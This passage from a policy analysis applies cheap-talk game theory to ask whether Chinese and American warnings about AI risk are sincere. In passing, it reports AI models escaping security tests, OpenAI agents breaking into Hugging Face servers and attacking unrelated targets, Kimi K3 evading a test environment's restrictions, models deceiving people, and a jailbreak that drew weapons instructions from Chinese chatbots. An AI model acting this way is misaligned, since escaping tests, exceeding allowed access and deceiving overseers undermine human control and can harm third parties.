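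For example, suppose a receiver thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is treacherous, in which case a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise the chance is 1%. The receiver therefore puts the overall risk of catastrophe from a race at about 3%. Given the payoffs in the table, it would be willing to sign a joint slowdown but tempted to cheat. The sender's laboratories then run a secret test that would give an alarming result 80% of the time if AI is treacherous and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the sender warns of danger only after an alarming result, the receiver should raise its estimate to about 10%, which is high enough for it to comply with the slowdown.

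If the receiver thinks that a sender with a reassuring result would issue the same warning half the time, the warning raises the receiver's estimate only to about 4%, and the receiver would still cheat. Doubt about the sender's honesty then leaves the sender without a reliable partner as well as without a sympathetic hearing.

How much the receiver learns about AI depends on what the sender knows that the receiver doesn't. If both governments have read the same published research, the sender's fear adds little. It adds more if the sender has seen a model evade control and kept the incident secret. A government can also sincerely fear AI on poor evidence, or warn of a real danger that it privately dismisses. A rival that believed such a warning would be right about the danger, even though the government was lying about its fear.

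The shared danger gives both governments more reason to be honest, since neither benefits if the other causes a catastrophe through ignorance. But it also raises the reward for a successful lie. In the payoff table, a receiver persuaded that the chance of catastrophe exceeds 40% would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

### Talk between governments that fear each other

Talk can also prevent an arms race that neither side wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Almost all possible governments would prefer that neither arm, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few would arm whatever the other did.

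The few governments that would arm whatever their rival does can cause an arms race even if neither government involved is one of them. Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses 1.2, and a government that arms alone gains 0.05. Governments with costs below 0.05, one in twenty, always arm. Because a rival might be one of these, any government with a cost below about 0.11 is better off arming. That raises the chance that a rival will arm to 11%, so governments with costs up to 0.17 arm too. The proportion rises to 25%, then 34%, and within ten steps every government arms.

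Baliga and Sjöström showed that an exchange of free, non-binding messages can stop this. Each government says either "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing.

| Type of government | What it says | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Dove | Arms whatever the rival says |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Arms unless the rival also says Hawk |
| Normal | Dove | Arms only if the rival says Hawk |

The fairly tough government gives up the chance to lull its rival because it cares most about matching what the rival does, and saying "Hawk" removes all doubt about what the rival will do. Once these governments have identified themselves, a normal government that hears "Dove" is probably facing another normal one, and can risk staying unarmed. If very tough governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

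The drawback is that very tough governments pose as doves and sometimes arm against a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström proved that no exchange of cheap talk can prevent an arms race without this drawback. They cite the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's. British leaders thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking, but he was signing treaties he did not intend to respect. By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they agreed to the 1963 test ban.

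Their remedy fails in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to arm whatever the other does. In the payoff table, with V at 100, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe below about 7% prefers to race whether or not its rival slows. Cheap talk could therefore help only if most governments were considerably more worried than that. The model also assumes that one government's type reveals nothing about the other's. That assumption is more plausible for a leader's appetite for dominance than for an estimate of AI's danger, since both governments face the same technology.

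The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would help even when both sides preferred mutual restraint. A government would like its rival to believe a promise of restraint whether or not it meant to keep it, so the promise isn't self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this in a laboratory and found that messages greatly increased cooperation. But the volunteers played for small sums and had no history of hostility.

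People who don't control policy can also start a race with public statements. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds an insider, who might be a politician or an intelligence service, who knows how one country's leader is leaning. A hawkish insider issues a provocation only when the leader is wavering. The rival sees the provocation, expects the leader to turn aggressive, and prepares to fight. The leader expects this and does turn aggressive. Both countries end up worse off than they would be without the insider, even though everyone knows what the insider wants.

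A dovish insider can't calm this kind of conflict, because that person would send the same soothing message whatever the leader was thinking. Doves have influence only where a government backs down when it expects aggression, and even there a peace campaign makes its own country more conciliatory and the rival bolder. No state in the payoff table backs down only when it expects aggression, since any government frightened enough to slow against a racing rival would also slow against a restrained one. It may therefore be easier for an official who wants an AI race to provoke one than for a worried colleague to prevent one.

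### One statement, two audiences

A government's warning about AI reaches its own investors and voters as well as its rivals. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make a speaker honest. For example, a firm wants lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither would believe the firm in private, but it may tell the truth when both are listening, because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other.

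The payoff table can illustrate this. Suppose the rival slows down if it believes a warning, the sender keeps racing, and calm investors are worth 50 to the sender. If the sender is afraid and admits it, it gains 60 from the rival's slowdown and loses 50 from investors, a net gain of 10. If it is unafraid and says so, it forgoes 41 from the rival but keeps the 50 from investors, a net gain of 9. The sender is therefore honest in public, although in private it would always warn the rival and always reassure investors.

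This works only if the investors' calm is worth between 41 and 60. If it is worth 20, both types of government issue warnings. If it is worth 80, both profess confidence.

Making talks public can also stop leaders from being as honest as they would be in private. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement at a summit were public, the leaders might do nothing but posture. A government that publicly denies any danger may therefore admit it privately to its rival, so the denial is poor evidence of what it has said in private. If a sender can prove its statements, however, it may disclose everything in private while hiding it in public, but will never do the reverse, according to *Lobbying with two audiences*.

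Public attempts at reassurance also leave a record. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) modeled two groups that meet repeatedly and can send each other reassuring messages that place a burden on the sender. If the burden is too light, aggressive groups send them too, and if it is too heavy, nobody does. Between those extremes, private messages make conflict less likely to start. If messages might leak, a publicly known success can lead to permanent peace, and a publicly known failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend private channels unless the public is likely to build on a single success. For AI, this favors testing an offer privately before announcing it.

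### Why governments often believe diplomats

Governments often act on what foreign diplomats tell them, even when the diplomats have reasons to lie. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argues that reputation explains this. A state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed later, so it has reason to be honest about minor disputes so that it will be believed about major ones. Sartori's main case is China's failure to deter the United States in Korea in 1950. Beijing sincerely warned that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, but Washington did not believe it. Sartori attributes the disbelief to earlier threats over Taiwan that Beijing had not carried out.

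In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager argued that a state that makes a threat, even privately, risks convincing the other side that it is an enemy, and the other side may then arm or look for allies. A government that cared little about the issue would not run that risk, so making the threat shows that a government cares. A demand that a rival slow its AI program could work similarly. Suppose the damage to relations from such a demand would set a state back 50 units. A fearful state that expected to gain 60 units from the demand would make it, but an unafraid state that expected to gain 41 would not.

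Reputation is a weaker check on professed fear than on threats. Other states can see when a state backs down from a threat, but a government that warned of a 20% chance of catastrophe can still claim to have been right if none occurs. If an unafraid government gains 41 by lying and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the risk will deter it only if its reputation for honesty is worth more than 410. False claims are easier to expose when they are specific. If a minister says that a national laboratory lost control of a model in March, a defector or a leaked report could contradict the claim. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies' declarations of good intent likewise become informative only if they reliably accompany good behavior.

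Sartori and Trager also mostly explain how states show that they are willing to fight. A government that professes fear and proposes joint restraint is trying to show that its aims are compatible with its rival's. Yoder (2026) considers this harder in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. One obstacle is that a rising state may cooperate only while it is weak, so a country that is behind in AI but catching up has trouble proving that it would still want a slowdown once it was ahead. Another is that cooperation often puts even honest states in danger. If they hesitate for that reason, a dishonest state can hesitate too without revealing its aims.

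## How to read China's warnings about AI

China trails the United States in AI but is catching up, so it has the problem Yoder describes. It has to prove that it would still want restraint once it was ahead. One way to judge each Chinese warning is to ask whether a government that was not afraid would have issued it just as readily.

### The official record

| Date | Who spoke | Main audience | Danger named |
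|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry, in the Global AI Governance Initiative | Developing countries | Misuse, unreliable systems, exclusion from the technology |
| November 2023 | China and 27 other countries, in the Bletchley Declaration | Other governments | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental |
| May 2024 | Chinese diplomats in Geneva | American officials | None, reportedly, until Washington lifted chip controls |
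| February 2025 | Founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Delegates at the Paris AI summit | Unspecified risks to humanity's future |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping in Shanghai | Foreign delegates, then Chinese readers | Loss of control, misuse |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Chinese officials | Political unrest, hacking, spying, foreign technology barriers |
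| 16 November 2026 | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Party members | Faked recordings, hacking, military misjudgment, loss of control, a threat to human survival |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, meeting President Trump in Shenzhen | The American government | AI in military decisions, by the American account |

None of these statements includes a published call for China's own developers to slow down, though other Chinese figures have come closer to making one. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. It also reports that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, neither of whom speaks for the government, have called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it.

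A government that did not fear AI could easily have endorsed both 2023 texts. The China Media Project notes that Xi unveiled the Global AI Governance Initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of investment abroad. In the AI initiative, China asked developers to keep AI under human control, but it also opposed technological monopolies and supported a United Nations body for AI. Those positions would appeal to poorer countries whether or not AI was dangerous. The Bletchley Declaration did mention catastrophe, but it was not binding, and China would have lost a place in the discussion by refusing to sign.

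Chinese regulators first explicitly described a loss of control over AI in September 2024, in a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A second version a year later added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The framework is better evidence of fear than the 2023 texts because its readers included Chinese companies and officials, whom Beijing had no reason to frighten just to send the United States a signal.

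The founding of CnAISDA is weak evidence by itself. Britain and the United States already had AI safety institutes, and a government that did not fear AI would also have wanted a counterpart to send to summits. The choice of leaders is more informative. They include Xue, Zeng and Andrew Yao, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo quotes Yao warning in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yao also called for attention to existential risks. A body meant only for show could have had less worried leaders, although famous scientists also make good ambassadors.

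In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. He compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua explained that without reins such a horse might become a wild one, and said in another commentary that control was not meant to put AI development in shackles. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. A leader who wanted those countries' support but did not fear AI could have made these offers without mentioning loss of control. But Xi gave up little by mentioning it, because the 2023 initiative already contained the phrase about human control and the speech did not commit China to any limit.

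Security minister Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September, in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, has a narrower subject. The Chinese text lists six dangers: political unrest stirred up with faked videos and automated accounts; AI-driven hacking; spying and data leaks; foreign monopolies on technology; strain on law and social order; and a transformation of warfare. Losing control of an AI system is not among them, and the list doesn't show that Chen has considered human extinction. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* reports similar earlier warnings from Chen about cyberattacks, data leaks and rumors.

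Chen seems to have meant what he wrote, and to have been writing mainly for other Chinese officials. He cited two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of how far automated hacking had advanced. China Daily's English summary for foreign readers, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), omits both names, which is strange if the aim was to press Americans to restrain those models. Chen's remedies included a platform to monitor AI risks, faster legislation and more research on chips. He opened the essay, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, by calling AI a strategic industry, with innovation as its driving force and security as a baseline requirement.

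Qing Yuan's essay is harder to explain without some real concern about losing control. Qing Yuan warns about human survival in a single sentence, writing that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect. Qing Yuan introduces this danger as more alarming than the ones before it.

The proposed remedies are much milder than the danger. Qing Yuan wants governments to set red lines for safety but leave industry room to experiment, and suggests that rivals begin by cooperating on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected extinction soon would be unlikely to start with these. Qing Yuan justifies the approach by saying that geopolitical rivalry has made a comprehensive agreement unlikely for now and has already delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

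When *Qiushi*'s website reran the warning on 27 November, it published only the first part of the essay, without the complaint about export controls. This slightly weakens the suspicion that the warning was included to support the complaint. However, the editors may have just been splitting up a long essay, and they linked to the full version.

Most of what the public knows about Xi's discussion of AI in Shenzhen comes from the American side. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, and China's own short record adds little. If China were feigning fear to impress foreigners, it might have publicized the discussion more, but it could also have kept its record short to avoid being held to a promise.

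### The case that the concern is tactical

The Geneva talks, the first between the two governments on AI, are the best evidence that Beijing uses AI safety as leverage. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*. The article also reports complaints from American diplomats that China has a history of using dialogue this way. In 2022 China broke off talks on climate change because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

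The payoff table helps show how much the refusal reveals. Compared with a joint race, a joint slowdown is worth 180 more to the fearful state (30 against −150) and 10 less to the unafraid state (30 against 40). Suppose that holding out for chips has a one-in-ten chance of winning a concession worth 20, an average gain of 2, but ends any chance that the talks will lead to a joint slowdown. If that chance was 5%, the fearful state loses an average of 9 by holding out, so it would rather talk, while the unafraid state would hold out. If the chance was only 1%, the fearful state loses an average of 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2, so it holds out too.

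Neither government was proposing a slowdown in May 2024, so even a frightened Chinese government might have thought it had little to lose. The Geneva talks are therefore only weak evidence that the Chinese government was not afraid. They also reflect its views before it had published its first explicit account of how AI might escape control.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the same magazine that China's stated concerns are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Some Chinese commentary does have this purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Writing on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (钟言) called the episode proof that America's market-led policy paid too little attention to safety and could let AI get out of control.

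Some Chinese analysts also regard warnings about AI as a way to compete. An article from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes AI risk assessment as "strategic gamesmanship". In its account, American talk of existential risk presents Silicon Valley's companies as essential partners in controlling the danger, while China presents AI safety as a global public good that a few nations should not monopolize. A Chinese official who suspects such motives behind American warnings may feel justified in using China's own warnings strategically.

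Weak safeguards in Chinese models also cast doubt on the government's concern. Alex Colville of the China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. He used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but that OpenAI had long since blocked. The trick took about five minutes, whereas the British government's testers have reported that some models take up to seven hours to break. DeepSeek's own technical papers report that such attacks succeed up to three times as often on its models as on competitors' equivalents.

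Companies' carelessness does not prove that the government is unafraid, but Beijing can make companies careful when it wants to. The China Media Project describes a 2025 standard that requires developers to maintain at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly, and that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. When Colville asked Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, both gave a stock answer about the government's own efforts. The comparison is a little unfair, because resisting a trick is harder than deflecting a plain question, but it suggests that in 2025 the state cared more about political content than about instructions for making weapons.

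Weak safeguards have other possible explanations. Chinese models may not yet have been powerful enough to worry their makers, or the companies may have lacked time and money for testing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can rely on American work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A government that shared this view could fear AI and still leave the expensive research to the Americans.

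Colville also found a commercial motive for sounding safe. An expert commentary that accompanied the second safety framework said the framework would "gain international trust" and lay a foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad. But The Straits Times found an expert interpretation on the regulator's website that said the purpose was to guard against a loss of control that threatened human survival. A government can adopt safeguards because it fears catastrophe and also use them to promote its AI abroad.

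### The case that the concern is sincere

A government that only wanted to slow the Americans down would have little reason to alarm its own Party members. In a July commentary in *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan blamed the United States but also wrote that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong Yan explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will escape control entirely. The commentary also quoted a skeptic, Yann LeCun, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Six months earlier, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had printed a conversation with Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

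Publishing alarming articles about AI at home carries some risk for the Chinese government. The State Council wants AI to reach 70% of China's economy and society by 2027, and officials who read that AI could escape human control may be slower to adopt it. A government that wasn't afraid could have blamed America for the Hugging Face break-in without repeating Hinton's estimate. But foreign analysts read *Qiushi* closely, as its editors surely know, so an article in a Party journal can also be a message to Washington.

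Some Chinese readers found Qing Yuan's essay less dramatic than Sheehan did. jacquesthibs reports that some read *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), usually translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as "intelligence burst". That could mean just a period of fast progress, whereas Americans who speak of an intelligence explosion usually mean AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate. The looser reading makes the essay less radical, though the clause about human survival remains.

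Chinese AI companies were openly pursuing self-improving AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Executives don't usually talk this way about work they expect the government to forbid.

The growth of safety work within China also supports the case for sincerity. Seventeen companies pledged in December 2024 to test their models for dangers, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "surprising consensus" with American developers in the pledge. Colville replies that ten of the seventeen also had input into the standard on political content, so they may have understood "safety" mainly in the Party's sense. More recently, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against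 use in cyberattacks. A government that didn't fear AI might fund such research too, because it sacrifices much less than slowing down AI development would. The research may matter more for its effect on policy, because Chinese officials take ideas from experts. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* cites Sheehan's view that a "world of ideas" among intellectuals helps inspire and shape policy.

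In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see the second safety framework as a sign of growing concern about loss of control. Sheehan is more cautious about attributing that concern to the top leadership. He told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge new evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. If he is right, a serious enough incident could frighten those leaders even if they were not frightened in 2023.

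MIRI's memo makes the most hopeful case, arguing that China has consistently signaled a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Its examples include Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in 2023 that humans must be able to press a "stop button", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang comparing reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. However, most of the statements MIRI collected were for foreign audiences at the United Nations, in Davos, at international conferences and on a panel with Senator Sanders. They show that Beijing has publicly committed itself to the idea of global rules and would look inconsistent if it rejected a reasonable proposal, but they are much weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believe.

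### Readings in between

Much of the record fits a government that is sincerely afraid, but mostly of political unrest and cyberattacks. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary on Chen's essay in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, argues that the Party worries most about keeping political control. The state-affiliated think tank mentioned in *AI Safety in China #24* accepts that people might lose control of AGI, but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term.

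The phrase "loss of control" may refer to something less than catastrophe. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) observes that Chinese writers have no established definition of it and generally use it for any failure to meet whatever standard of control they have set. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued rules for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. An official who promises to prevent loss of control could therefore mean preventing an agent from deleting a company's files.

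A government with these priorities would eagerly join an agreement on cyberattacks but would be an unreliable partner in a halt to superintelligence development. Like the mildly fearful state in the payoff table, it would sincerely want a joint slowdown but could gain by breaking it. American officials would be right to think Beijing was sincere, but they could still lose by trusting it without inspections.

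Disagreement within the Chinese system could also explain why the texts differ. The internet regulator's framework describes AI competing with humans for control, but the minister of state security left this off his list of dangers, and a foreign ministry spokesperson complained about "fear-mongering" the day after the minister's essay appeared. Officials can also use Xi's horse metaphor selectively, since those who want more AI can stress that the horse should run fast and those who want more rules can stress that it should run steadily. The choice of delegates for Geneva may likewise have reflected which ministry was in charge. Colville warns foreigners encouraged by Chinese scientists that even sincere scientists may be unable to push against the government's priorities.

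The concern may also be growing. In 2024, Chinese regulators could not rule out that a future AI might escape human control. By November 2026, Qing Yuan was writing that the most advanced models already showed signs of doing so. The Hugging Face break-in happened between those dates, and in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment. Chinese leaders could not blame the Kimi K3 incident on American carelessness, as they could the break-in.

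The timing of the warnings gives some support to this reading. China has wanted relief from chip controls since October 2022, so if that desire alone explained the warnings, the most alarming ones should have come early. But a tactical warning became more useful in September 2026, when Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation made Americans more receptive to slowing down. That change in opinion might explain Qing Yuan's essay, but it cannot explain Xi's speech or Zhong Yan's commentary, which came before it.

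Chinese officials have also been more willing to discuss the dangers of American models than of Chinese ones. Zhong Yan wrote about OpenAI's models, Chen named Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Qing Yuan named none. An official account of how a Chinese model escaped control would be much better evidence of fear, because it would embarrass a Chinese company and give foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

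## How to read American warnings about AI

American companies have published embarrassing accounts of their own models escaping control, something Chinese officials have not done for Chinese models. But the American government has sounded less afraid of AI since 2025 than before. A foreign official who wants to know whether the United States fears AI has to weigh its companies' statements against its president's.

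### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Date | Who spoke | Main audience | Fear or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden, in an executive order | American AI companies | Fear of misuse and of models that evade human control |
| November 2023 | Vice President Harris in London | Foreign governments | Fear, mostly of misuse |
| November 2023 | The United States and 27 other countries, in the Bletchley Declaration | Other governments | Fear of catastrophic harm |
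| January 2025 | Biden, in his farewell address | American public | Fear, and a wish to stay ahead of China |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance in Paris | Foreign governments | Confidence |
| 13 September 2026 | President Trump | American public and investors | Confidence |
| 25 September 2026 | The White House, after Xi's visit | American public and China | Mild concern |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump in Shenzhen | Chinese government | Confidence |
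| 20 November 2026 | Trump, describing the Shenzhen talks | The public | Mild concern |

Biden's executive order is the best evidence of fear in this list, because he was addressing American companies and had no reason to alarm them just to influence Beijing. The order made companies report safety tests of their largest models to the government, and its examples of dangerous abilities included evading human control through deception. Chinese regulators published nothing comparable until September 2024.

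Two days after the order, Harris said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, both forms of misuse, could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. A listener who took "existential" to mean loss of control over AI would have misunderstood her.

Chinese officials heard these warnings just after Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern about China in particular, and then a policy of slowing China down. Biden also combined the two concerns in his farewell address, when he called for safeguards and said that America, not China, must lead.

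Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and three weeks later Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance had a motive to sound confident, because he was also urging the governments there to build on American AI. He was less sure in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The fearful state in the payoff table would give the same answer, because it also keeps racing if its rival does, but so would an unafraid politician who wanted an excuse.

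Trump expressed confidence in September 2026 when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Yet when Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced the results of the visit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

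The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is weaker evidence of fear than it sounds. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" where the American text uses "super intelligence". An incident channel also requires little from either government, and a government that didn't fear losing control of AI might still want one so that neither side mistook a malfunction for an attack.

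In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" the next day does not necessarily contradict his warning. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI, which is different from an agreement between two governments. Neither side published any details of the guardrails, so it is also hard to tell how much Trump had agreed to.

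Trump's government has acted more worried about AI than he sounds. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 and signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies in September. Either his confidence is partly feigned or his officials are more worried than he is. The contrast with Biden also shows a state's type changing with its officials, as Patell and Guest warned.

### How Amodei's warning was received

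The clearest American warning of 2026 came from a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He thought a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

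Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, but he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

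Amodei's plan treated China as a danger as well as a partner. He would let the democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard explains in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

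The timing made a friendly reception in Beijing less likely. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, ABC News reported. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

The *Global Times* responded to Amodei on 13 September with its "Cold War playbook" editorial. As quoted in the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It also said that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", using the fear Amodei had expressed as an argument against his plan.

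The foreign ministry replied the next day. Guo criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" together and said that all parties should cooperate on AI, so he may have objected more to the confrontation than to the fear.

Most of the experts the *Global Times* interviewed attacked Amodei's motives and remedies. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory to admit that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Two days later, in Qi's report on the American debate, the industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. The payoff table supports Ma's view of what each side wants.

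This hostility did not stop the two governments from cooperating. According to Reuters' sources, they were already planning to discuss the risks of advanced AI in mid-September. They announced their dialogue and incident channel less than two weeks after Guo's reply. Amodei's warning was a poor test of whether China would respond to an American warning, because the Chinese government could reject his plan and still take the danger seriously.

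### Why the demand for chip controls weakened the warning

An offer of a verified joint slowdown is some evidence of fear, because an unafraid state loses 10 points if the rival accepts (30 instead of 40). Now suppose the sender also calls for chip controls, which give it 20 points whatever the rival decides. An unafraid state then gets 60 if the rival refuses the slowdown and 50 if it accepts. Both are more than 40, so an unafraid state would make the combined request as readily as a frightened one, and the rival learns nothing about which it is facing.

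The calculation assumes that the request helps bring about the controls. If Washington were certain to impose them anyway, an unafraid state would again lose 10 points when the rival accepted the slowdown, and the offer would again be evidence of fear. A Chinese official reading Amodei could not assume that the controls were certain, because Amodei was openly lobbying for them.

Amodei's language caused another problem. In a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. Political leaders, whom the study did not test, may be less easily offended, but they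 would still have to defend any agreement at home.

### How a frightened person could want both

Someone who sincerely fears AI can still want chip controls. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if those projects avoided disaster. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes China's AI will obey its government. But Amodei covers both possibilities in the passage Bauschard quotes.

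Chip controls can also make it easier for a frightened government to slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that this lead is large enough for it to slow down. In the payoff table, suppose that the controls again add 20 points to the sender's payoff if both sides race or both slow, but 45 if only the sender slows, because a rival short of chips can gain little from the delay.

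| Sender's payoff with chip controls | Fearful state (p = 0.2) | Unafraid state (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −130 | 60 |
| Only the sender slows | −125 | 46 |
| Both slow | 50 | 50 |

With the controls, a 15% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify slowing down while a rival keeps racing, compared with 40% without them. The fearful state would now slow down even if its rival did not, which it would not do without the controls, while the unafraid state would still race. A rival can therefore learn more from what a government does once it has the controls than from its request for them.

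Amodei's history gives some reason to think he was sincere. He had argued publicly for chip controls in January 2025, mainly to keep China from gaining the lead. Washington already accepted that argument, so he didn't need to warn about runaway AI to make the case for controls. Asking his own industry to slow down was likely to annoy the president, and it made it easier for American critics to attack Amodei. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the opposite complaint to Beijing's.

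In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei still wanted safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that these controls make China more likely to engage on safety. That may be true if Beijing concludes that it cannot win the race. But Beijing may also conclude that Washington will never let it catch up, in which case it would have little to gain from talking.

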